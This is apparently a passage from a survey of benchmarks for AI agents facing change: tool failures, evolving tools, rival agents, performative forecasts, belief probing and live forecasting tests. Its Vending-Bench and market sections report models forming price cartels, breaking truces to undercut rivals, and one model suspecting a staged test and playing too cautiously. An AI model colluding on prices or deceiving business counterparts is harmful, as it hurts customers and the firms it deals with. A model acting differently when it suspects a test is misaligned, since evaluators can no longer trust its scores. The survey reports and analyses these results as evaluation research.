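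A slow agent would have the same trouble in the shop. If it spends ten minutes perfecting an order but the supplier stops taking orders after five, a rough order sent sooner would have been better. Froger and colleagues propose that agents respond quickly to routine matters and save long reasoning for difficult ones. To do that, an agent has to estimate how hard a problem is and how long its own thinking will take.

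Gaia2 also has a set of tasks with added noise, in which tools fail at random and irrelevant messages such as spam arrive. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 35.4% of these. It averaged 48.2% over the five kinds of task without noise or helper agents, though the noisy set draws on only some of those tasks.

The tasks about adapting to events mostly test whether the agent acts on news it receives. The request to watch for Kaida's reply identifies what might change, and the software notifies the agent of important events by default. ARE lets a designer choose which events trigger notifications, so the same tasks could test detection if the agent had to open the messages app to find the reply.

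### Tools that fail openly and tools that give wrong answers

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that comes closer to testing detection. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a failure and once with each of four kinds of failure, which are either open or hidden and either temporary or permanent. An open failure returns an error message, while a hidden one returns a normal-looking but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary failure affects only the first call to the tool, so the agent can try again. A permanent one affects every call, so the agent needs another tool or, if there is none, has to stop instead of inventing a result.

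Zhu and colleagues ran the tasks with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. Without failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. With failures, their completion rates were as follows.

| Failure | Claude, no warning | Claude, warning | Gemini, no warning | Gemini, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
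| Open, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Hidden failures were by far the hardest, and the warning raised success on them about four- to sixfold. The models could evidently recognise many of the wrong answers but rarely suspected them without the warning. Similarly, Phukan and colleagues found that models often discovered recent deaths once they searched. Some of the gain may come from the advice on recovery, which was in the same prompt. Testing a prompt with only the warning would show how much the warning alone contributes.

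The warning could also make an agent distrust tools that work. Zhu and colleagues used it only in the runs with failures, so they can't tell from their results whether this happens. An agent that checked every answer three times would recover from many failures but waste much effort checking working tools.

Replanning is difficult even when detection is easy. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of open temporary failures, where trying again is enough, but from only 38% of open permanent ones. For hidden failures, the recovery rates were about 28% for temporary ones and 18% for permanent ones. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task completion but only 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues infer that larger models alone won't solve the problem, but six models from four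 developers are weak evidence for such a trend.

An agent can detect a temporary hidden failure if it repeats the call and gets a different answer. With a permanent failure, the tool returns the same wrong answer each time, so the agent has to find the answer implausible or compare it with another source. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a variant in which the temporary failure lasts for two calls, so an agent that takes two matching answers as proof would accept the wrong one.

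The same paper reports a flaw in ToolMaze's software. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept all of them in the record. The model could later see the other calls and wrongly treat them as completed. The flaw may therefore have caused some of the failures in the original results. For a fairer test, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* changed the software to keep each reply only up to its first tool call, then repeated all the affected runs.

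### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), the agent plans household tasks without knowing all the constraints. Some concern the world, such as a missing object, and others concern what the user will accept. When a plan breaks a constraint, the software reveals that constraint and the agent tries again. If the agent forgets an earlier constraint while satisfying a new one, it can go back and forth between plans that both fail.

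The constraints exist from the start, so the agent's information changes but the household doesn't. In the shop, the agent might propose a Sunday delivery and be told that the depot is closed, then propose Monday and be told that the owner is away. It has to remember both answers, but it never has to discover for itself that a plan has failed. It also learns of the problem before anyone has loaded a lorry, so it only has to propose another plan.

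### When new tools make old tasks harder

A change can also disrupt an agent by giving it more options. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) added tools, written procedures called skills, or specialist helper agents in three to six stages, and retested agents on earlier tasks after each addition. It removed nothing, so whatever had worked before was still possible. Its main test of forgetting started a fresh agent at every stage, so outdated memories could not explain a drop in performance.

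The largest relative loss of earlier performance was 5.3% with tools, 4.0% with skills and 34.7% with helper agents. The 34.7% comes from a set of tasks in which the agent, Codex running GPT-5, had an overall success rate of about 4% to 5%. A third of that rate is less than two percentage points, which could be one or two tasks. An overview in the same paper gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, but the low success rate makes any large percentage for helper agents unreliable.

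Extra tools sometimes helped. On a set of office tasks, an agent completed 30.2% when it had the whole collection of tools and 26.0% when it had only the tools each task required. But with the whole collection, it used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

Ke and colleagues also examined why agents with more helpers failed office tasks that they had solved before. This happened more often because the agents stopped calling some of the old helpers that had contributed to their success than because the new helpers distracted them.

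Letting agents learn from earlier stages had mixed effects. One memory system raised success on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but most of the learning methods did not improve performance on a second set of tasks. A method that rewrites the agent's instructions, when used with skills, improved performance on that set's earlier tasks by 14.9% but worsened it by 4.0% on newly added ones. Ke and colleagues propose replacing and retiring tools in future versions, which would also test whether an agent can abandon a procedure that has stopped working.

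### Adding detection and the cost of mistakes

These benchmarks can measure replanning because their designers know what a good response is. CostBench calculates the cheapest remaining sequence after each change, and ToolMaze lists every valid way around a failed tool. The benchmarks test detection less, because agents often receive an error message, a notification or an instruction to watch for changes. Only ToolMaze's hidden failures, when agents are given the ordinary prompt, require them to suspect a problem on their own.

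The benchmarks also provide little information about mistakes that are hard to undo. ToolMaze counts extra tool calls but not the harm from booking a flight with a wrong date. Gaia2 fails a run for a wrong action, but it treats an unnecessary calendar entry the same as an unwanted taxi. Neither benchmark can show whether an agent becomes more careful when a mistake could do more harm. An agent should do so with the supplier's contract, where a larger possible loss calls for more confidence.

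A designer could add cancellation fees to CostBench and vary them between runs. Some price changes should be large enough to justify a new plan and others too small, because otherwise an agent that always switches would get full marks. In the rice example, the agent should move the sacks to the station when that costs £15 and leave them on the lorry when it costs £25.

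## Experiments with other agents that adapt

Suppose a rival shop opens across the street and also uses an agent that learns. The rules don't change, but each shop's best price depends on what the other has learned to charge. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* that each learner faces a non-stationary environment, especially when all of them update at the same time. When the opponent changes slowly, their agent restarts learning on a schedule, much as in the work of Besbes and colleagues. An opponent that changes faster can learn to exploit the strategy that has been working for the agent.

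### How a winning pattern becomes a losing one

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins £1 if the coins match, and player B wins £1 if they differ. Suppose B expects A to show whichever side A has shown more often, and shows the opposite. If A has shown both sides equally often, B keeps its previous expectation. B has watched A show tails in four practice rounds, so it starts by expecting tails and showing heads.

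A now shows heads every time. It wins the first five rounds, but each win also adds a heads to B's count. By round 6 the count is five heads to four tails, so B starts showing tails, and A loses every round in which it keeps showing heads. After round 5, heads has a perfect record and no chance of winning the next round. If A judges heads by its whole history, heads still looks good after round 9, with five wins in nine. If A switches to tails after round 10, when the record has fallen to half, it wins seven rounds before B adapts again.

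A could avoid this by choosing at random with equal odds, which breaks even on average against any opponent but never profits from an opponent's mistakes. A could also keep the same count as B and show whatever B is about to show, which would win every round. B's count is the hidden variable that makes this world look non-stationary, and a player that knows the count faces a fixed problem. That advantage lasts only until B starts to predict A in the same way.

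### Forecasts that change what they predict

An agent can also change other people's behaviour by publishing a forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who stops studying after a prediction of a poor exam result. When predictions go wrong, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, but here each new model changes the data again.

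The theory replaces the usual fixed distribution of data with D(θ), the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone deploys the model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the outcomes that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model, θₛ, only has to be the best model for the outcomes in D(θₛ), which it causes, so its performative risk can be higher.

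Suppose the shop publishes a forecast q of its supplier's late rate, and the supplier gives priority to customers who expect punctual deliveries. The late rate then becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. A forecast of 40% is stable because it produces a late rate of 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. A forecast of 0% is wrong, since 20% of deliveries are still late, but its expected score is 0.20, the best available. The stable forecast is accurate but makes deliveries late more often, and a monitor that looks for surprise would not detect this because the late rate matches the forecast.

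If the shop starts with a forecast of 10% and retrains after each batch of deliveries, its forecasts run 10%, 25%, 32.5%, 36.25% and so on, halving the distance to 40% each time. For a loss that is smooth and curves upwards around a single minimum, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on one stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε is how far the outcomes move for each unit of change in the model, and β is how strongly a change in the outcomes changes the gradient used in training. γ is how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, which limits how far the model moves in response. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this is below 1. For the Brier score, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which the supplier meets with an ε of 0.5.

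A stronger reaction can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose the shop forecasts its number of Saturday customers, and exactly 100 come when it forecasts 100. For every 10 customers it adds to the forecast, 15 stay away to avoid the crowd. If it forecasts 110, 85 people come. If it then forecasts 85, about 122 come, and if it next forecasts 122, about 67 come.

Even when retraining settles, the result can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The same happens in the shop if the supplier's late rate is 0.1 + 0.8q. Retraining settles at a forecast of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% would both score 0.10.

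*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't describe what people want and instead assumes they react smoothly to the model. Player B's reaction isn't smooth, because one more heads changes its choice completely. B also reacts to everything A has done so far, whereas D(θ) depends only on the current model. The theory is therefore a better fit for a crowd that reads a forecast than for a single rival that learns.

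### Reading a model's beliefs about its opponent

To do well against a rival, an agent has to form a belief about it, update the belief and act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested these steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using three kinds of game:

- In matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive payoffs from a table that both can see. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
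- In a version of Kuhn poker, three models each hold a secret card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four models give one-word clues about a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word, and the others try to identify it.

Sobotka and colleagues recorded numbers from the middle layers of each model just before it chose an action. They then trained a linear probe, which combines these numbers in a weighted sum, to predict a hidden fact such as the opponent's card. They tested the probe on separate games and compared its predictions with the model's answers to a direct question about the same fact. The probe was more accurate in four of five comparisons, so the recorded numbers contained information that was missing from the models' answers.

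A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw history of the game. This baseline did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. But it stayed near chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, so the model had already done some of the inference for that task.

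The beliefs became less accurate when inferring them took several steps. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the prompt gave each type's strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, and sometimes fell almost to chance when the model had to work out the strategies from payoff tables.

### How agreement with Bayes' rule decayed

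Suppose type 1 chooses A 80% of the time and type 2 chooses it 40% of the time. If the opponent chooses A, the log odds that it is type 1 should rise by ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If it chooses B, they should fall by ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. These changes are the log-likelihood ratios that CUSUM adds up, and a given move should change the log odds by the same amount in round 20 as in round 1.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation, across many games, between these correct changes and the actual changes in the models' beliefs. It is 1 if the actual changes are exactly proportional to the correct ones. In early rounds, the probed beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as the games went on. For the probed beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the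 matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon.

A correlation can be high even if every update is half the right size, so the researchers also measured the size of the updates. In the matrix games, Llama's early updates were about right and its later ones were too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were also more accessible in Llama's internal representations than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating at the end.

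Updates that are too small would be a serious weakness against an opponent that adapts, but the opponents in the matrix games had no memory and never changed, and the secret cards and words in the other two games stayed the same throughout. The study's example prompt for the matrix games also includes the statement that players may adapt as they play. A model that took this into account could reasonably give its earlier conclusions less weight, so part of the departure from Bayes' rule may not be an error.

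### Where the link from belief to action broke

In the matrix games, the models would have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best action for their own probed beliefs. That count includes small gains, but the average loss was large. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34. It would have scored about 97 by choosing the best response to its own probed belief. So Llama's main problem in these games was failing to act on what it had inferred.

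One cause was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was best. Sobotka and colleagues relabelled the actions and found that the bias followed the letter rather than the first position in the list.

They also changed the models' internal numbers to push the models towards believing they faced a particular opponent. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, this moved the models' choices closer to those they made against such an opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. With gpt-oss in poker, it worked no better than chance. Writing the probed belief into the prompt affected the models' choices more and partly corrected the preference for A, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

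The models had to answer the matrix games with a single letter and no written reasoning, and much stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.4 mini showed little gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Competing vending machines

Business simulations let the agents affect one another. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine and found that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule. In the harder version now in use, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and sets its prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and even a trusted one can go out of business.

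In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, every agent runs a machine at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gave these results.

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | In competition (average of four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
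| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Competition reduced its balance by 27% and Grok's by 25%, but Opus's by only 12%. With so few games, the order of Opus and Grok could easily be due to chance. Sol also led when each model ran alone, so it may have won more by buying cheaply than by anticipating its rivals.

An earlier round included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol used an agreement to make its rivals predictable. All three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. Sol won that round, although Opus 5 had the higher average balance when each ran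 alone, $11,182 against $9,619. These counts don't show whether a rival refused to trust an agent that had already cheated it, which would be more direct evidence of adaptation.

A model can also do badly because it suspects a test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th when running alone, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected that the designers had staged the event, and the simulation did include such events. But Fable placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and earned less than models such as GPT-6 Sol.

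### A market where the rivals decide the score

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied the rivals. Four sellers set prices at the same time for 200 rounds, without communicating. Each seller was a cheap language model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest available setting. Each saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself short notes. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models.

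Each unit costs a seller 1.00. If every seller competes as well as it can against the others' prices, they all charge 1.33, and a monopoly would charge 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and lowers each rival's to 0.08. Lee measured collusion as the share of the extra profit available to a monopoly that the sellers captured:

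collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Four copies of Claude reached 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and never settled. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to set the highest price, and its rivals charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This did little harm when Gemini competed against copies of itself, but it let other models take its customers.

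### Choosing the opponents

A designer who wants comparable scores can test every agent against the same fixed pool of opponents. The pool can include opponents that learn, as long as each always learns by the same method. Player B, for example, adapts during a game but responds in the same way whenever its opponent repeats the same moves. However, agents or the people who build them may learn how these particular opponents play. A player that keeps the same count as B wins every round of matching pennies against B, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do against anyone else. A fixed pool also goes out of date. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An agent that had prepared for Opus 5 would expect agreements that Opus 5.5 refuses.

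Held-out opponents, which the builders never see before the test, make such preparation harder, but a score against them depends on how much they resemble the opponents used in development. If the held-out opponents all use small variations of B's method, an agent can do well without learning to handle new kinds of opponent. A low score against very unusual opponents may matter little in practice. Outsiders also can't check how fair the selection was while it stays secret, and each published result helps builders guess which opponents it includes.

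The designer can instead let all the agents play each other and calculate ratings, as chess organisations do. The opposition then improves as new agents enter. But a rating only measures an agent against its current opponents, so it can rise because the others got worse. It can also hide large differences between pairs. Suppose X beats Y in 80% of games, Y beats Z in 80%, and Z beats X in 80%. If each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every game is even. Adding two more copies of Y raises X's average success from 50% to 65% and lowers Z's to 35%, although no agent has changed how it plays.

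Publishing the result for every pairing would reveal such cycles and let readers weight the opponents themselves, but it wouldn't separate adaptation from general skill. To do that, the designer could have some opponents switch strategy partway through and compare the agent's results against them with its results against opponents that don't switch. If the agent also had to predict its opponent's next move, the designer could tell whether it failed to notice the switch or noticed it but responded poorly.

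## Forecasting tests whose answers nobody knows yet

In most of the experiments described so far, the designer knew what would change and what a good response would be. But nobody knows the answer to a question about an event that hasn't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter or whether OpenAI will file to list its shares before 15 March. A model can't have memorised the answer or find it online, and the examiners can't word the question to suit it. This makes unresolved events the cleanest test of how an agent deals with unknown consequences.

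Forecasting tests measure only some of the skills an agent needs. A forecaster states a probability and waits for the outcome, so it never has to revise a plan and has no way to commit resources to one.

### How a live test runs

A live forecasting test has four steps:

1. The examiners write a question with a deadline and name the source that will settle it. For the shop, they could ask whether the delivery log will show more than 20% of March orders arriving late.
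2. Each agent researches the question and submits a probability before the question closes. The organisers time-stamp the forecast so that nobody can alter it later.
3. The event happens or the deadline passes, and the examiners look up the answer. They discard questions that turn out to be ambiguous.
4. They score each forecast, usually with a proper scoring rule, so that honest probabilities earn the best expected score.

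FutureX, a live test with weekly rounds, scores answers instead of probabilities. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its four levels, which range from multiple-choice questions to open-ended and numerical ones. The hardest level counts for 40% of the total, and numerical answers earn partial credit for being close. Because the agent doesn't state a probability, its score can't reflect how uncertain it was.

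### Bots and professionals in FutureEval

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined their forecasts into one team forecast, for example by taking the median on yes-or-no questions. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way and compared the two teams.

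| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a bot team 20 points behind gave it about 49%, and one 1.25 points behind about 59%.

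The 95% confidence intervals for the second quarter of 2025 (−28.6 to −11.4) and spring 2026 (−4.9 to 2.4) don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The smaller change from spring to summer could easily be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26. That implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is compatible with a tie or a modest lead for either side.

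The near tie depends on how Metaculus formed the teams. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Individual professionals also did better against individual bots than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

Average scores can also hide differences between questions. The professional team did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were 3.5 points ahead on numerical questions, 2.5 behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 behind on multiple-choice questions. These samples are small, but if the pattern is real, a season with more numerical questions would favour the bots.

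De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the bots' success may owe more to thorough research than to good judgement. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A person could do the same research, but few would have the time.

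### ForecastBench's finding of parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), tested 17 language models. The test now also accepts systems that search for information and combine several models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value against equal accuracy is 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute says "likely" because p-values this high mean only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

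ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute considers the market result more significant, because market questions often need judgement about one-off events.

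Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on the same sort of data as the dataset questions. Systems may also copy market prices. Good Judgment cites the Institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market. Nobody knows the outcomes during a live test, but an agent that can see other people's forecasts can copy a good market and score well without forecasting anything. FutureEval at least hides the professionals' forecasts.

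The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The Institute estimates how they would compare on newer questions and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Do good forecasts show good revision?

An agent can score well without ever revising its forecast. Suppose one agent gives an event a 70% chance, then 20%, then 5% as evidence arrives, while another says 40% each time. If the event doesn't happen, the agent that never revised has the better average Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.18 (lower is better). FutureEval scores each question at a single moment, so its scores show even less about how agents revise their forecasts.

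*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows forecasts over time by replaying past events to an agent in order and hiding everything after the simulated date. It tests 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all from March to May 2026. Each event has at least three forecast dates, and on each date the agent can search only the news published by then.

In one setting, the agent starts afresh on every date, without seeing its earlier forecasts. In another, it keeps a notebook from one date to the next, with its current belief, the evidence and any open questions. The table shows average Brier scores, where each event's score is summed over all its possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771 over the whole test.

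| Forecaster | First third of each event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without research | About 0.77 | About 0.77 |
| Models with research, starting afresh | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with research and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models improved only when they could read the news, so the gain came from new evidence. Most of the gain came at the steps where the most evidence had appeared. For models that started afresh, the score improved by 0.071 at the quarter of steps with the most new evidence and by 0.007 at the quarter with the least. However, Ye and colleagues counted new evidence from the notebooks of other models, so they didn't count developments that every model missed.

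This shows that the models can use new evidence, but not that they can revise a belief, because a model that starts afresh has no earlier belief to revise. The models with notebooks did have one, and they improved by about the same amount. Across all dates, the notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. Its clearest benefit was to lower the cost per forecast for each of the five proprietary models, by between 8% and 33%.

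Recognising evidence seems to have mattered more than searching for it. Models that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more over the course of an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for the number of searches. In AdaExploreBench, too, extra probing did not guarantee better decisions. The 0.74 correlation comes from only 12 models, though, and may just mean that stronger models are better at both recording evidence and improving.

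The market improved more than twice as much as the models. Traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive. Ye and colleagues also favoured dates when market prices had moved a lot, which may make the market look better.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to revise its forecasts. It replays the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 one day at a time, with 330 questions, all open from the start. Each day the agent can read the new articles, change any of its forecasts, and move on to the next day. The questions offer no options, so the agent has to think of the possible answers itself. Because a forecast can't change the news, the designers could use real events instead of simulating how the world would react.

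GPT-5.5 did best, with the right answer as its top choice for 25% of questions. Several agents scored worse than if they had made no forecasts. They also handled revision in different ways:

- In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus forecast on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without changing anything. Goel and colleagues had to add instructions that encouraged updates.
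- GLM 5.1 was rarely overconfident, but it revised the least and performed poorly.
- GPT-5.5 improved throughout, but 27% of its wrong final forecasts gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

Some agents treated reasons they had written down earlier as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Keeping a notebook can therefore hinder revision, even though it also reduces the work involved.

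GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister in the same direction as traders in the prediction market, but later. On the Super Bowl, it revised its forecasts before the traders did. Since nobody knows the ideal forecast on a given day, market prices are a useful reference for the timing of revisions, even though they can be wrong.

Researchers could also test whether a model revises its forecasts by the right amount. As Akke and colleagues did with laboratory decisions, they could check whether high forecasts tend to fall later and low ones tend to rise, which is a sign of overreaction. They could then use a step-by-step record like AuditForecast's to find which judgement caused it.

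### Keeping the answers out of a replay

Live tests are slow. FutureEval's spring tournament began in January 2026, and Wilson (2026) published the analysis in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Nobody can rerun the tournament for a newer model, because the outcomes are now public. A replay gives a score immediately and puts every model in the same situation, but the answers already exist and can leak to the agent. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through the information an agent receives from leaks through what a model learned in training.

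To keep answers from leaking through training, designers choose events that happened after the model's training data ended. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it supplied the right date, 15 November, although it may have guessed from earlier reports of a planned visit. A model's release date is a safer cutoff. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

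Leaks through web pages are harder to block, because a page can keep its old date while its contents change. A page of historical share prices, for example, may include the price the agent has to predict. Search rankings can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, probably because the ranking reflected the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

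A question's inclusion in a replayed test can also reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is taking a replayed test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another had this kind of flaw.

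Chai and colleagues measured how much answers leaked through the web can raise scores on past questions. Their system, Agentic Time Machine, lets an agent search the live web but filters every search result and page through a language model that is given the question, the simulated date and the answer. The filter removes anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the simulated date. Five models answered 61 past FutureX questions with and without the filter, which lowered their scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, for example, fell from 69 to 35. Scores with the filter correlated strongly with scores on the live version of FutureX.

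Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that a filter with access to the answer can distort the evidence. Agentic Time Machine withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome. If this happens often, the agent sees a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones, and the fall in scores after filtering overstates the leakage.

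FABench, Wang and colleagues' test, screens pages by their timing alone. Its 287 questions all have a simulated date of 1 July 2026. The agent can search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. It can also search the live web. A language model that is not given the question or the answer reviews each live page and withholds it if it contains information from after the simulated date or if its timing is unclear. In the runs that used only the web, the reviewer withheld 16% of pages.

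Wang and colleagues checked for leaks in three ways. The same reviewer rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning and found 14 that it had wrongly let through. They also compared the two sources. Research in the archive alone, which by design contains nothing later, gave about four fifths of the improvement that agents achieved with both sources, so leaked web pages can't explain most of it. They then tested the models without research. On FABench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the best model reached only 55, which suggests it had not memorised many of the outcomes. This check matters because most of the models came out after 1 July. FABench's makers could also see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions, a weakness that no page filter can fix.

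### Comparing scores from different months

A better score in a later month doesn't mean that an agent has improved, because the events may have been easier to predict. An agent that gives every event a 10% chance has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05 when 5% of the events happen, but 0.25 when 30% happen.

Many of a month's questions may also depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about US politics after an election that either candidate seems equally likely to win. An agent that picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate will win will be far off half the time and will probably top the leaderboard the other half. A careful agent has a better expected score but little chance of beating every agent that bets this way in a single round.

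The most direct remedy is to compare agents on the same questions at the same time. This ranks them for one month but doesn't show progress between months, so designers also need a common reference point. FutureEval uses its team of professional forecasters. The gap between them and the agents fell from 20.0 points to 0.26, which is more informative than two raw scores would be, but the gap can also change with the mix of questions or the people on the team.

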